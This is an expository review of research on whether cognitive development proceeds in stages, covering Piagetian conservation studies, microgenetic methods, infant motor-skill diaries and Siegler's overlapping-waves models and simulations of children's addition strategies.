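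Much less training can be enough to teach conservation. Gold had 29 children of about 5½ count two rows of objects on eight trials and say whether the rows had the same number. Twenty-two then passed one standard test of number conservation, and 20 passed another. Six weeks later, 19 also conserved liquid, even though liquid can't be counted. A comparison group of 19 children saw the same rows but did not count them first, and none conserved on any task at any time.

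Botvin and Murray had first-grade children who could not conserve either discuss the problems with children who could, or watch others being tested. Both groups improved dramatically, and they were not just repeating what they had heard. The children who already conserved tended to say that one change made up for another or that the change could be reversed, while those who had just learned tended to say that nothing had been added or taken away.

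Gelman took these results to mean that brief training uncovers an ability that children already have. But people can also learn quickly, so the training may have taught them something new. Piaget's colleagues proposed instead that training works best for children who are already in transition, and they had evidence that such children benefit more. Both explanations imply that a five-year-old who fails the standard test may already have much of what is needed to pass it, so failing is poor evidence that the child's thinking is organised differently.

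### Three ways to defend stages

Defenders of Piaget can distinguish competence (what a child understands) from performance (what the child does on a particular task). A child who understands conservation might still fail a task with clay because weight is confusing. The distinction is reasonable, but critics can also use it to argue that three-year-olds understand conservation too and that Piaget's tasks hide it. A theorist who uses the distinction freely can place the understanding at any age.

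Bryant and Trabasso suspected that young children failed at transitive inference because they forgot what they had been told, so they made sure the children remembered. They used five sticks of different colours and lengths, hid the lower ends in a box, and taught the children which stick was longer in each neighbouring pair until they knew it. The children then compared the second and fourth sticks, which they had never seen as a pair, and were right at least 78% of the time. Those who remembered the neighbouring pairs best also did best on the new one. Trabasso later found that children seem to picture the sticks in a row and read off the answer, but adults do that too.

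Another defence is that Piaget's critics attacked a position he had given up. According to Schonfeld, Piaget played down stages in his later writings and described the move from preoperational to concrete operational thought as essentially continuous. From the 1960s he and his colleagues also paid more attention to what preoperational children could do. This defence makes the findings on early competence less damaging to his later theory, but it gives up the claim that a sharp boundary exists.

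Flavell (1982), in *On Cognitive Development*, concluded that development might look more like a series of general stages "if only we knew how and where to look." He saw good reasons for a child's thinking to be uneven: many skills develop independently, evolution may have prepared people for some tasks more than others, and children differ in their talents and experience. But he thought it might be more uniform in everyday life than in tests, and in the child's first reaction to a problem than in what the child does with it afterwards. It might also be more uniform at the beginning and end of learning something than in the middle.

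These are suggestions for research and do not cancel the results from Piaget's own tasks, but they do expose a weakness in those results. Many children given a battery of tests at 6 or 7 are in the middle of learning several things, which is when Flavell expected the least consistency.

### Stages as ceilings

Neo-Piagetian psychologists kept general stages but redefined them as limits on how complex a task a child can manage. Robbie Case and Juan Pascual-Leone recast Piaget's theory in terms of information processing, arguing that a child can hold and relate only so many ideas at once. If this capacity grows with age, it sets an age-related limit on performance in every task. How close a child comes to that limit on a given task depends on practice, familiarity and help, so performance should vary across tasks.

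Kurt Fischer described the levels by how many ideas a skill brings together. Fischer and Bullock compare conserving clay with understanding that a man can be both father and doctor to the same girl. To conserve clay, the child has to coordinate length and width in two pieces of clay. To understand the relationship, the child has to coordinate two roles for each person, doctor and father for the man, patient and daughter for the girl. The tasks look very different, but on Fischer's analysis they have the same structure and belong to the same level.

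Fischer and Bullock found considerable agreement among such theories on the approximate ages of four reorganisations in middle-class Western children:

| Age | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| About 4 | Relating two simple ideas, such as one's own view and another person's |
| 6–7 | Dealing systematically with several relations between concrete things |
| 10–12 | Using general definitions and some hypothetical reasoning |
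| 14–16 | Relating one abstract idea to another |

A limit on children's mental capacity helps explain several findings that were problems for Piaget's version. A task with four sticks demands less than one with ten, and a child who has thoroughly memorised the lengths has more capacity left for comparing them. Siegler also found that five-year-olds learned less from the same training than older children who had started with the same rule. Limited capacity could explain this, but he also observed that the younger children were less likely to take in the relevant information, which could explain it too.

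The main difficulty is measuring the limit on a child's capacity. The number of ideas a task requires depends on how the theorist divides it up, and a child may find a simpler method that needs fewer. If the only evidence for a child's capacity is the tasks the child passes, then using capacity to explain why the child passes them is circular. Halford and Wilson tried to avoid this by defining a unit of information mathematically in advance, but Gelman and Baillargeon thought the approach needed more empirical support. The theorists also disagreed about whether the change at age 4 is a separate level or the start of concrete operations. Fischer and Bullock thought that spurts of improvement could show that the levels are real, but accepted that most of the necessary research on schoolchildren had not been done.

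### Sudden change in one concept

Fischer and Bullock also wrote that children's behaviour changes gradually, and most psychologists agreed. But few studies had tested the same children often enough to show whether the change was gradual or sudden. Van der Maas and Molenaar put a computer in each of four classrooms and tested 101 children aged 6 to 10 on conservation of liquid, 11 times in seven months.

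Each child watched liquid move on a screen from one of two glasses into a third glass of a different width, and pressed a key to say which side had more or that the amounts were equal. In half of the main problems, equal amounts ended up at different heights, and in the other half, unequal amounts ended up at the same height. A child who judges by height gets both kinds wrong in a predictable way, so researchers can infer the child's method from the answers.

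Thirty-one children judged by height in some sessions and conserved in others. Of these, 24 improved greatly between two sessions, within three weeks. One child switched during a pause of about 30 seconds mid-session. The children who did not make this change showed no significant improvement over the seven months. If all children acquired conservation gradually, we would expect these children to have improved too.

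Some children went through a phase of answering "equal" to everything, even when the amounts had been different from the start. Children who were changing from judging by height to conserving accounted for 15 of the 27 times this happened, and seven of them did it just before they began to conserve. Van der Maas and Molenaar suggest that the children had discovered that pouring leaves equal amounts equal, then applied this too widely.

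The researchers also looked for hysteresis, in which a switch in one direction happens at a different point from the switch back. They rolled a ball of clay into a sausage 10, 20, 40 and then 80 centimetres long, and shortened it in the same steps. One child thought the weight was unchanged until the sausage reached 80 centimetres, then said the ball was heavier, and still said so when the sausage was back at 40. Only a few of the 65 children showed such patterns, and van der Maas and Molenaar called the result inconclusive.

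They also conceded that a fast but continuous change could fit between two sessions. They lined up the records of the 24 children at the moment of change and found that a sudden step fitted the scores better than a smooth curve, but they had picked those children because their scores rose sharply, which weakens the comparison. Their scoring also gave each child one strategy per session, which could hide some switching of strategies from one problem to the next. Even so, the finding that 24 of 31 children changed this fast is good evidence against slow improvement in conservation of liquid.

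But this is only one concept, and number may develop differently. Siegler found that children aged 3 to 9 judged liquid and clay either by the most obvious dimension or by whether anyone had added or removed anything, with no intermediate rule. When judging number, many children aged 4 to 6 used a mixture of the two rules.

### Broad stages and narrower ones

Gelman and Baillargeon concluded that the evidence no longer supported a major change in kind between preoperational and concrete operational thought, but left open the possibility of stages within particular domains. The two kinds of stage differ considerably in how well they meet the six criteria.

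| Criterion | Concrete operations as a broad stage | Narrower changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Fails for several of Piaget's predicted orders | Largely holds for clay: amount, then weight, then volume |
| Qualitative difference | Doubtful, since preschoolers reason in similar ways on easier tasks | Plausible for liquid, where children stop judging by height and reason about the pouring |
| Abruptness | Fails, since the abilities develop over many years | Plausible for liquid |
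| Concurrence | Fails, unless the theorist allows gaps of several years | Some support from liquid and clay, which children handle very similarly |
| Organising structure | Little support for the structures Piaget described | Some support for comparisons of quantity |
| Independently measured cause | Not established; processing capacity is a candidate | Not established |

Even a single school subject may be too broad for a stage to cover, and it is still unclear how narrow a stage would have to be. Evans studied what elementary school children understood about zero, infinity and negative numbers, and found no correlation in how the three concepts developed. Even the ideas of infinity and "forever", which seem nearly identical, did not develop together in the same child.

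## Microgenetic methods for watching change as it happens

Van der Maas and Molenaar tested children on conservation of liquid about every three weeks, and most of those who learned to conserve did so between one session and the next. Nobody observed the children between sessions, so what happened in those three weeks is unknown. In *The microgenetic method*, Siegler and Crowley recommend a method meant to fill such gaps. It has three defining features. Researchers observe children throughout the change, until their behaviour is fairly stable again; they hold sessions frequently relative to the speed of the change, perhaps several a week for a change that takes two months; and they analyse every trial.

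"Genetic" here refers to origins, not genes. Brock and Taber (2016), in *The application of the microgenetic method to studies of learning in science education*, trace the word to the psychologist Heinz Werner, who in 1956 used it for the unfolding of a perception, thought or action over seconds to days. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky had already argued for studying processes while they are changing, because "it is only in movement that a body shows what it is". According to Siegler (2004), in *Microgenetic Analyses of Learning*, both men thought that short-term change was long-term change in miniature, with the same causes and sequence of stages. Piaget disagreed. He thought development was spontaneous, whereas learning was provoked by a teacher or an experimenter and limited to a single problem or structure. If he was right, watching a child learn something over several weeks might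 reveal little about long-term development.

*The microgenetic method* (Flynn, Pine and Lewis, 2006) lists five questions that Siegler asks of the data, four of which are close to the criteria for a stage.

| Question | What researchers want to know | Nearest stage criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Does the child start to think differently, or do the same thing better? | Qualitative difference |
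| Rate | Is the change sudden or slow? | Abruptness |
| Breadth | Does it extend to other tasks? | Concurrence |
| Variability | How much does one child's behaviour differ across similar problems, and do different children change in similar ways? | None |
| Source | What brings the change about? | Independently measured cause |

Variability has no counterpart among the criteria, but for Siegler it is a large part of what a theory of development has to explain.

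### Eight children learning to add

One of the best-known microgenetic studies is by Siegler and Jenkins (1989). Jones and VanLehn (1991) describe its procedure in *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses*. Eight children met an experimenter every week for 11 weeks and solved about 15 spoken addition problems each time. After each problem, the experimenter asked how the child had got the answer, said whether it was right, and gave a gold star if it was. The researchers then used videotapes of the sessions to classify what the child had done on every problem.

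The children were 4 and 5 years old and already knew the "sum" strategy, which their school taught. To add 2 and 5 this way, a child counts out two fingers, counts out five more, and then counts all seven from one, which makes 14 counts. Siegler and Jenkins wanted to see whether the children would discover the "min" strategy, in which a child starts from the larger number and counts on ("five, six, seven"). The name refers to the smaller, or minimum, number, which is how many steps the child counts on.

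Seven of the eight children discovered it, with no help from the experimenter. All eight also used an intermediate method, the shortcut sum, in which the child counts once from one to seven. Children who discovered both methods generally discovered the shortcut sum first.

Many theories of learning at the time held that people discover a new method when they reach an impasse, a problem that no method they know will solve. Siegler and Jenkins included problems such as 23 + 1 to create impasses, since a child does not have 23 fingers to count. But of the six problems they list on which children first used the min strategy, only one, 1 + 24, contained a large number. The others were easy, such as 4 + 1 and 2 + 5, and some of the children had already solved the same problem by another method. The hard problems led children who already knew the min strategy to use it more, but did not lead the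 others to discover it. A researcher who had tested the children only before and after the hard problems could easily have concluded that impasses had forced them to invent the strategy.

The tapes also gave evidence against Robert Neches's detailed computer model of the discovery. The model moved from the sum strategy to the min strategy by removing wasted steps, and it had to pass through two other methods on the way. One appeared six times in the study, always in the same child and only after that child had discovered the min strategy. The other never appeared. Without a record of every trial, Neches could have replied that the children used both methods briefly and nobody noticed.

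Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland (2014) point out in *Two Plus Three Is Five* that use of the min strategy in the study rose sharply in the last quarter of the problems because the researchers had just introduced the hard ones. On a graph that doesn't show when the hard problems began, the rise could be mistaken for a developmental spurt.

### Explaining someone else's answer

Judging number by the length of a row often gives five-year-olds the wrong answer, unlike the sum strategy, which is slow but works. In *How Does Change Occur*, Siegler (1995) repeatedly gave number conservation problems to five-year-olds who had done poorly on a first test, and divided them among three kinds of training. One group heard only whether each answer was right. A second group heard this and also had to explain their own answers. The third group heard the correct answer and then had to explain how the experimenter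 had known it.

The children who explained the experimenter's reasoning learned the most. Explaining their own answers did not help as much, perhaps because children who had just given a wrong answer then argued for it. Pine and Messer found a similar result when children watched an experimenter solve balancing problems that the children could not solve themselves. Flynn, Pine and Lewis report that 70% of the children who tried to explain the solutions improved, compared with 50% of those who only watched.

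The kind of explanation matters too. *What leads children to adopt new strategies?* (2006) examined how five-year-olds learn class inclusion, the understanding that a bouquet of roses and other flowers must contain more flowers than roses. Children learned more, and went on learning for longer, from logical explanations of an adult's correct answers than from empirical ones. Because the researchers varied the possible cause, these experiments are better evidence about the source of a change than a record of its timing would be. They do not show that children who learn to conserve at home do so by explaining other people's answers.

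### Seven sessions compared with a year

In *A microgenetic/cross-sectional study of matrix completion*, Siegler and Svetina (2002) directly compared change in the laboratory with change between ages. In matrix completion, a child chooses the picture that belongs in the empty cell of a grid. If the top row holds a large red bird and a small red bird, and the bottom row starts with a large blue bird, the missing picture is a small blue bird.

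In a study of 135 Slovenian children, Siegler and Svetina compared the changes over seven sessions with the differences between six-year-olds and seven-year-olds, and found the two patterns highly similar. This is the best evidence here against Piaget's sharp distinction between learning and development. But similar patterns can have different causes, and the comparison covered only one year of age.

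Children's errors became more varied shortly before they discovered the correct strategy, which then quickly became the main one. The min strategy spread much more slowly in the addition study, perhaps because children who kept using the sum strategy still got the right answers and had little reason to give it up. The children in the matrix study also got better at conservation. This could be because the two tasks depend on a common underlying organisation, or because the children had formed a habit of attending to more than one dimension at a time.

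Close observation sometimes shows that children change abruptly, as when they learn to organise things they have to remember. Schlagmüller and Schneider (2002) tested children aged 8 to 12 in nine weekly sessions spread over 11 weeks. In each session, the children had three minutes to study 20 picture cards, which they could sort into groups such as animals and vehicles if they thought of it. Individual children jumped from random arrangements to nearly perfect sorting. They jumped at different ages, so average scores rose smoothly with age, which had led psychologists to assume that each child improved gradually.

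Flynn and Siegler (2007), in *Measuring change*, conclude that the results of studies comparing age groups are less tidy than they look. With memory, what looked like gradual change concealed sudden jumps. Gradual change can also look like a sudden jump.

### How infrequent observation changes the shape

Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008), in *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, measured how much researchers miss when they observe less often. Each day, the parents of 11 infants marked on a checklist which of 32 motor skills, including sitting, crawling and walking, they had seen. Under the study's strict definitions, standing meant balancing for at least three seconds without holding on to anything. Not every infant performed every skill, and the researchers discarded records with too many gaps, which left 261 records, each of one skill in one infant.

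The skill appeared once and stayed, or appeared once and later disappeared for good, in only 15.7% of these records. In the rest, it switched between absent and present 3 to 72 times. One infant stood every day after standing for the first time, while another switched 21 times over several weeks.

The researchers then thinned the records to simulate less frequent observation. They kept every second entry, every third, and so on up to every thirty-first, and filled each gap with the last entry they had kept. They did this for every possible starting day so that the result would not depend on which day they chose.

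| Observations | Average number of changes seen | Records that look like a single step |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 11.7 | 16% |
| Weekly | 2.5 | 59% |
| Monthly | 1.2 | 93% |

An invented example shows why this happens. Suppose an infant stands on days 9, 12, 13, 16, 18 and 19, and every day from day 21. A daily record contains nine changes between standing and not standing. A researcher who visits on days 7, 14, 21 and 28 records no, no, yes, yes, and concludes that the infant began to stand between days 14 and 21 and kept standing from then on. To notice a reversal, the researcher has to visit on a day when the infant stands and again on a later day when the infant doesn't. This is less likely with few visits, and a yes-or-no record has no middle value to suggest that the infant's standing was still inconsistent.

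Measuring height infrequently has the opposite effect, making sudden growth look gradual. Michelle Lampl and colleagues measured infants daily and found that they could grow as much as 1.65 centimetres in one day, then not at all for days or weeks. Weekly measurements still show spurts, though fewer and larger ones. Measurements three months or a year apart show only the total growth across many spurts and pauses, and connecting them gives the smooth curve on a standard growth chart.

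In both cases, researchers miss whatever happens between observations. Height can take any value, so a line drawn between two measurements passes through heights at which the child may have spent almost no time. With a yes-or-no record, the line jumps from one answer to the other because there are no values in between.

More frequent measurement can also help find a cause. Lampl's group implanted a sensor in the leg bones of lambs and took a reading every 167 seconds for three weeks. They calculated that 90% of the growth took place while the lambs were lying down, although the animals spent only a little over half of their time lying down. A growth chart could not have revealed this pattern, which suggests that bones lengthen when nothing is pressing on them.

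Infrequent observation also gives the wrong date for a new skill. To decide when a skill that comes and goes has arrived, Adolph and colleagues used a running total:

today's total = E + 0.8 × yesterday's total

where E is 1 if the parent saw the skill that day and 0 otherwise. If the infant performs the skill every day, the total climbs towards 5. The skill counts as established once the total passes 3.75, which takes seven days in a row from a standing start, and the researchers then trace the rise back to its beginning. With observations 30 days apart, the estimated date was wrong by 15 days on average, and 59% of the estimates were too late. (The procedure involved some random shuffling of days, which by itself moved the dates by about four days.)

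Errors like these affect three of the criteria for a stage. Monthly visits make a skill seem to appear abruptly. They can make two skills that appeared two weeks apart look simultaneous, because the infant has neither at one visit and both at the next. They can also reverse the apparent order of two skills if the earlier one happens to be absent during a visit. Even careful researchers can make these errors, and the first two make development look more stage-like.

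Psychologists have sometimes built theories to explain patterns of change that better records did not support. For example, several theories proposed a major change in thinking to explain why children seemed to switch suddenly from learning words slowly to learning them fast at about 18 months, when they knew roughly 50 words. Ganger and Brent (2004) found that for most children, a steady acceleration fitted the data better than a switch between two rates.

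Van der Maas and Molenaar's finding is open to a similar doubt. Even weekly observation missed more than three-quarters of the changes in most of the infants' records, so some of the children whose scores jumped may have gone back and forth between sessions. But the ability to conserve liquid may not come and go as standing does. In the class inclusion study, children who had discovered how to solve the problems seldom slipped back. And the child who began to conserve during a 30-second pause was being observed at the time.

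A record can also fluctuate while the ability itself is stable or slowly improving. Adolph and colleagues suggest that infants learning a skill are working close to their limits. An infant's best attempt at standing might last two seconds on Monday, four on Tuesday and two again on Wednesday while balance slowly improves, and under the three-second rule these days are recorded as no, yes, no. Chance also adds changes to the record. If an infant has fully acquired a skill but parents see it on only 95% of days, a record of 100 days will still contain about 11 changes. To tell these changes from a period of learning, researchers have to compare the early part of a record with the later, stable part.

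Engineers who record sound sample at more than twice the highest frequency they want to keep. Researchers have no such rule for observing development, because it rarely repeats at regular intervals and they usually don't know beforehand how fast it will go. Anyone deciding how often to save checkpoints of a neural network has the same problem. Adolph and colleagues recommend daily observation as the default. Observing too often takes time and money, and one family gave up the diary after three months because it was so gruelling. But researchers can always average a dense record later, and they can't recover changes they missed between observations.

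### Practice, self-reports and small samples

A four-year-old who gets 15 addition problems a week, with gold stars, has an unusual amount of practice and may discover the min strategy because of the study. Flynn, Pine and Lewis say that researchers need control groups to separate the effects of the procedure from those of development. A comparison with children tested only at the beginning and the end can show how much the extra sessions contributed, but not whether they sped up the normal course of change or produced one that occurs only in laboratories. Siegler and Svetina's comparison is so useful because it addresses this second question. Repeated testing does not always produce change, since some of the children in van der Maas and Molenaar's study did not improve.

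Asking young children how they got an answer is also risky. The question may change what they do next, though Siegler's conservation experiment offers some reassurance, since children who explained their own answers gained less than those who explained the experimenter's. Children also may not know how they got an answer, but Siegler and Jenkins had other evidence. Finger counting is visible on video, and solution times help show which strategy a child used, because the sum strategy needs 14 counts for 2 + 5 and the min strategy only two. Hansen and colleagues note that the children could not always describe their new strategies, so a study that relied on reports alone would have dated some discoveries too late.

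Deciding what counts as one strategy is harder. Some children in the addition study began counting the larger number first, but still counted it out from one. Siegler and Jenkins classed this with the shortcut sum, but Jones and VanLehn treat it as a separate step on the way to the min strategy. Hansen and colleagues go further and suggest that children may often put a method together as they go, from smaller pieces such as counting out a set of fingers. If so, the moment of "discovery" depends partly on the coding scheme, because finer categories would divide what looks like one large change into several small ones.

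Brock and Taber raise a related problem in their review of about thirty microgenetic studies of science learning. A pupil who explains something differently this week may have changed their mind, or may have had both ideas all along and used the other one this time. They propose that researchers choose a "static interval", a period in which they assume no underlying change takes place. Different answers within that period then count as coexisting ideas, and a lasting shift from one period to the next counts as change. This makes the assumption explicit, but researchers still choose the interval's length, and a longer interval will make more of a child's variation look like coexisting ideas.

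Most of the studies in that review were also small. A study of eight children can show that a child can invent the min strategy without being stuck, but not how many children do or whether the exceptions have anything in common. The diary study had only 11 infants, and eight of them had parents who were doctoral students or professors in psychology or anthropology. That probably made the records better and the families less typical.

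Online practice systems can supply much more data, because they record every answer. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate*, analysed 1.3 million observations from 27 datasets in mathematics, science and language, from elementary school to college. Students started at different levels, about 55% correct in the lower half and 75% in the upper half, but improved at very similar rates, typically by about 2.5 percentage points with each opportunity to practise. This is evidence about how much learners differ, but it is less informative about stages, because the statistical model assumes that each student improves smoothly and so cannot by itself show whether progress came in steps. The logs also mostly record whether answers were right or wrong, while Siegler and Jenkins had videotape that let them see how a child had reached an answer.

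Larger samples do not settle whether learning over weeks resembles development over years. Kuhn (1995), in *Microgenetic Study of Change*, argued that psychologists could not treat these studies as a view of natural change until they knew why and how the changes occur, whether they are general or confined to one subject, and whether people can change this way only during developmental transitions. *Strategies of Knowledge Acquisition* (Kuhn et al., 1995) reports an experiment relevant to the last question, in which community college adults and preadolescents worked on problems about physical and social causes twice a week for ten weeks. Both groups' strategies improved in a similar way, though the children improved less.

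The adults improved too, so this kind of change does not require a child who is about to enter a new stage. But this also makes it harder to treat microgenetic change as a small-scale version of development, because a process that also operates in adults may not be what distinguishes a ten-year-old from a five-year-old. The children started at a level similar to the adults' but gained less, which suggests that something that changes with age affects how much people learn from the same practice. Researchers can measure that difference in ten weeks, but to explain it they need to follow the same children for years.

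## The overlapping-waves model and how it works

Siegler's overlapping-waves model describes how one child solves one kind of problem, so testing it requires the trial-by-trial records that microgenetic studies produce. In the model, strategies coexist and their frequencies shift. It also covers how people choose and discover strategies. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, people choose adaptively among their strategies from early in learning, and their choices improve with experience. What they already understand about a subject limits the new strategies they come up with.

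Much of the evidence comes from studies of children's addition. Siegler and Araya (2005), in *Advances in Child Development and Behavior*, report that when children got the same single-digit problem twice in quick succession, about a third used a different strategy the second time. Learning explains little of this, because when one of the two strategies was more advanced, almost half of the switches were to the less advanced one.

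Children's choice of strategy depends on the problem. Four- and five-year-olds generally retrieve the answer to 2 + 1 from memory, but for 4 + 5 they mostly count everything from one (the sum strategy). First graders use the min strategy, counting on from the larger number, most often on problems such as 2 + 9, where it saves the most counting.

The mix of strategies also changes with age. The sum strategy is most common among preschoolers, and most children stop using it by second or third grade. The min strategy becomes common in first and second grade and then declines, while retrieval keeps increasing into adulthood. Even college students solve 10% to 30% of single-digit problems by counting on from one of the numbers or by turning a problem like 9 + 4 into 10 + 4 − 1.

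### A formula that fitted only the average

For about 15 years, most psychologists believed that first and second graders consistently added small numbers by the min strategy. Their evidence was how long children took. A child who counts on from the larger number should take

time = a + b × smaller number

where b is the time for one count and a covers everything else, such as hearing the problem and saying the answer. On this formula 6 + 3 and 9 + 3 take equally long, because both need three counts. Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, notes that the formula had fitted the times of groups and of individual children, in Europe and North America, and in both standard and special education.

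In a 1987 study, Siegler timed young children the same way and also asked them how they had solved each problem. When he averaged the times over all trials, the formula fitted again. But the children reported five different approaches, and most children reported at least three. They reported the min strategy on only 36% of trials. On those trials, the formula accounted for 86% of the variation in solution times. On trials where they reported any other strategy, it accounted for less than 40%. If the children had been making up their explanations, the formula should have fitted both sets of trials about equally well.

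Siegler's findings on when children use each strategy suggest why the formula fitted the average. Children mostly retrieve answers when both numbers are small and count from one when both are large. As the smaller number grows, they switch from a fast strategy to a slow one, so the average time rises even on trials where they don't count on from the larger number.

### How the simulations choose a strategy

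Siegler and his colleagues wrote computer simulations to show how children could choose strategies well without deliberately weighing them. The Adaptive Strategy Choice Model (ASCM), which Siegler and Shipley published in 1995, records how fast and accurate each strategy has been on the current problem, on problems with similar features, and on all problems. These records determine each strategy's strength, and the model is more likely to pick a stronger strategy. It also associates each problem with the answers it has given, right or wrong.

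The steps are easier to follow in the earlier version that Siegler described in 1988. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the program has three strategies for adding 2 and 7. The example multiplies the two records, following the description of a later version in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017).

| Strategy | Record on all problems | Record on 2 + 7 | Strength | Chance of being picked |
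|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from one | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Min | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 33% |
| Retrieval | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 17% |

1. The program picks a strategy at random, with the chances in the last column. Say it picks retrieval.
2. It draws an answer from those it associates with 2 + 7. If the association with 9 has a strength of 0.35 and all the associations add up to 1, it draws 9 with a probability of 35%.
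3. It gives this answer only if the association is stronger than a confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, then 9 is too weak, and the program goes back to the first step.
4. Say it now picks the min strategy. It counts "8, 9" and answers 9.
5. It strengthens the association between 2 + 7 and 9, perhaps to 0.40. The min strategy was quick and correct, so its two records rise too, perhaps to 0.52 and 0.46. The chance of picking it next time goes up from 33% to 37%.

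Over hundreds of problems, these small changes add up to waves. Counting contributes to its own decline, because each correct count strengthens the right answer until the program can retrieve it from memory, which is faster. Mistakes also have lasting effects. Children often work out 8 × 4 by adding up fours, and if they add one four too few or too many, they get 28 or 36. They make the same kinds of error when they later retrieve answers from memory, and so do adults under time pressure.

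The program also learns which strategy suits which problem. Kindergartners and first graders use the min strategy more on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5, although it saves counting on both. Siegler's explanation is that young children find each count harder when they start from a number other than one. Suppose that a count takes 0.5 seconds and goes wrong 2% of the time when a child starts from one, but takes 1.2 seconds and goes wrong 5% of the time when the child counts on. (These figures are invented too.)

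| Problem | Counting from one | Min strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 + 1 | 10 counts, 5 seconds, 82% correct | 1 count, 1.2 seconds, 95% correct |
| 5 + 5 | 10 counts, 5 seconds, 82% correct | 5 counts, 6 seconds, 77% correct |

With figures like these, the program comes to use the min strategy more often than counting from one for 9 + 1, and the reverse for 5 + 5, though it has no rule for matching strategies to problems.

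Lieder and Griffiths object that the later version learns which strategy works for each type of problem, which assumes that something has already sorted the problems into types. They propose that people instead learn to predict, from a problem's features, how well each strategy will do and how long it will take. People then choose the strategy with the highest value of

expected reward − (cost of a second × expected time)

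This lets someone choose a strategy sensibly on a problem unlike any they have seen. It also produces varied choices that shift with experience, so development could follow overlapping waves even if ASCM is wrong about how children choose strategies.

### How SCADS discovers a strategy

ASCM chooses only among the strategies its programmers supplied. Shrager and Siegler's Strategy Choice and Discovery Simulation (SCADS) starts with just the sum strategy and retrieval, and can discover others. Each strategy is a sequence of small operations. Operations that the program has rarely used take up its attention, by which Shrager and Siegler mean a limited supply of processing. As practice makes the operations stronger, they need less attention, and the program uses what is left over to look for improvements in its record of the last problem. It applies two rules:

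- If a sequence contains redundant steps, delete them.
- If a strategy works better in one order than in another, make a version that always uses the better order.

On 2 + 7, the sum strategy takes 18 counts, because the program counts every finger twice. The first rule deletes the separate counts of two and seven, which leaves the shortcut sum, a single count from one to nine. After more problems, the program's records show that it does better when it starts with the larger number. The second rule therefore makes a version that counts to seven first and continues "8, 9". But the problem already gives the seven, so counting up to it is redundant. Once the first rule deletes those counts, the program is using the min strategy, which takes only two counts.

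The same rules could also produce illegitimate strategies, such as counting the first number twice and ignoring the second. So before SCADS tries a new strategy, it checks that the strategy represents both numbers and includes both in the answer. Siegler and Jenkins had proposed that children have a similar "goal sketch", because no child in their addition study tried an illegitimate strategy.

Siegler and Crowley tested this idea in 1994. They had five-year-olds watch a puppet add in three ways and judge how smart each way was. Children who did not yet use the min strategy rated it much smarter than counting the first number twice, and even slightly smarter than the sum strategy, which they used most.

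Shrager and Siegler (1998), in *SCADS*, list eight parallels between the simulation's behaviour and children's. For example, the simulation discovers strategies in the same order as children, does so without having failed first, and uses a new strategy on few problems until it meets challenging ones. Siegler and Araya report that the simulation discovered the min strategy on all 30 runs. Some of the eight parallels are stronger evidence than others. The program never uses an illegitimate strategy because Shrager and Siegler built in a check to prevent it. Reproducing the order of discovery is more impressive, but they already knew that order when they wrote the program.

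Giles, Perfors and Mollica (2026), in *Rational cascades in strategy discovery*, offer a rival explanation. They see no evidence that children inspect and rewrite their own strategies, since children often have little insight into what they are doing. They also argue that once a program can rewrite strategies, it is unclear why more practice should matter. In SCADS, however, practice matters because attention becomes available for discovery only through practice. The first objection is harder to answer, because the puppet study shows that children can judge a strategy someone else performs, but not that they search their own strategies for redundant steps.

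In the rival model, a learner builds strategies from basic operations, such as counting and comparing two numbers, and favours simple strategies. The learner first tries to reproduce a teacher's demonstration, usually of the sum strategy, and then practises alone under pressure to be fast and accurate. The model moves from the sum strategy to the shortcut sum, then to counting on from whichever number comes first, and finally to the min strategy. *A rational cascade from teaching explains strategy discovery in development*, a conference paper on the model, reports that this progression occurs whether the pressure is for speed or for accuracy.

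When Giles and colleagues left out the teaching phase, the model skipped the sum strategy and the shortcut sum. This suggests that the order in which children discover strategies could depend partly on what adults show them first. But Siegler and Araya do not list counting on from the first number among the main strategies in the addition study, so the model may include a step that few children take.

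### A statistical version

Boom (2015), in *A new visualization and conceptualization of categorical longitudinal development*, calls overlapping waves a metaphor and points out that Siegler's well-known graph of them is hypothetical. To fit waves to real data, Boom and colleagues developed the Dynamic Overlapping Waves Model. It assumes that researchers can order the strategies from least to most advanced, that a person solves any one problem with one strategy, and that a single scale of ability underlies the choice. In a simplified form, a child with ability f uses strategy j with probability

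P(j) = Φ(tⱼ − f) − Φ(tⱼ₋₁ − f)

Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and tⱼ is the boundary on the scale between strategy j and the next more advanced one. For the least advanced strategy the second term is 0, and for the most advanced the first term is 1. The full formula also allows problems to differ in how sharply they separate children of different ability.

With three strategies and invented boundaries at 0 and 2, the formula gives these probabilities:

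| Ability | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 1 | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| 3 | Under 1% | 16% | 84% |

As ability increases, the first strategy becomes less common, the second becomes more common and then declines, and the third becomes the most common. The model gives each child a separate starting point and rate of progress, so it separates changes within a child from differences between children, which pooled percentages mix together. But it usually assumes that each child's ability changes at a steady rate, so a good fit would not show that development is gradual.

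De Bordes, Boom and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling children's Gear task strategy use with the Dynamic Overlapping Waves Model*, applied the model to 66 Dutch children aged about 11. On each of 30 problems, the children saw a chain of three to eight gears with an arrow showing which way the first turned, and had to say which way the last would turn. After every third problem, they explained how they had worked out the answers.

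| Strategy | What the child does | Children who used it at least once | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing or other | Guesses, or uses a method the researchers did not recognise | Not reported | 57% |
| Force tracing | Follows the push from gear to gear with eyes or hands | 62% | 73% |
| Classification | Labels the gears left, right, left and so on | 58% | 86% |
| Skipping | Labels every other gear, since these turn the same way | 24% | 94% |
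| Parity | Counts the gears, knowing that with an odd number the first and last turn the same way | 9% | 94% |

Children who mostly used the more abstract strategies were also faster. The fitted curves look like Siegler's waves: force tracing is the most likely strategy at average ability, and the last three strategies are about equally likely at an ability of 4. But the average child gained only 0.134 units of ability from one explanation to the next. At that rate, a child of average ability would need about 30 explanations to reach 4, and the study had ten. Most of the wave pattern therefore comes from comparing children with each other rather than from following any one child through the whole sequence.

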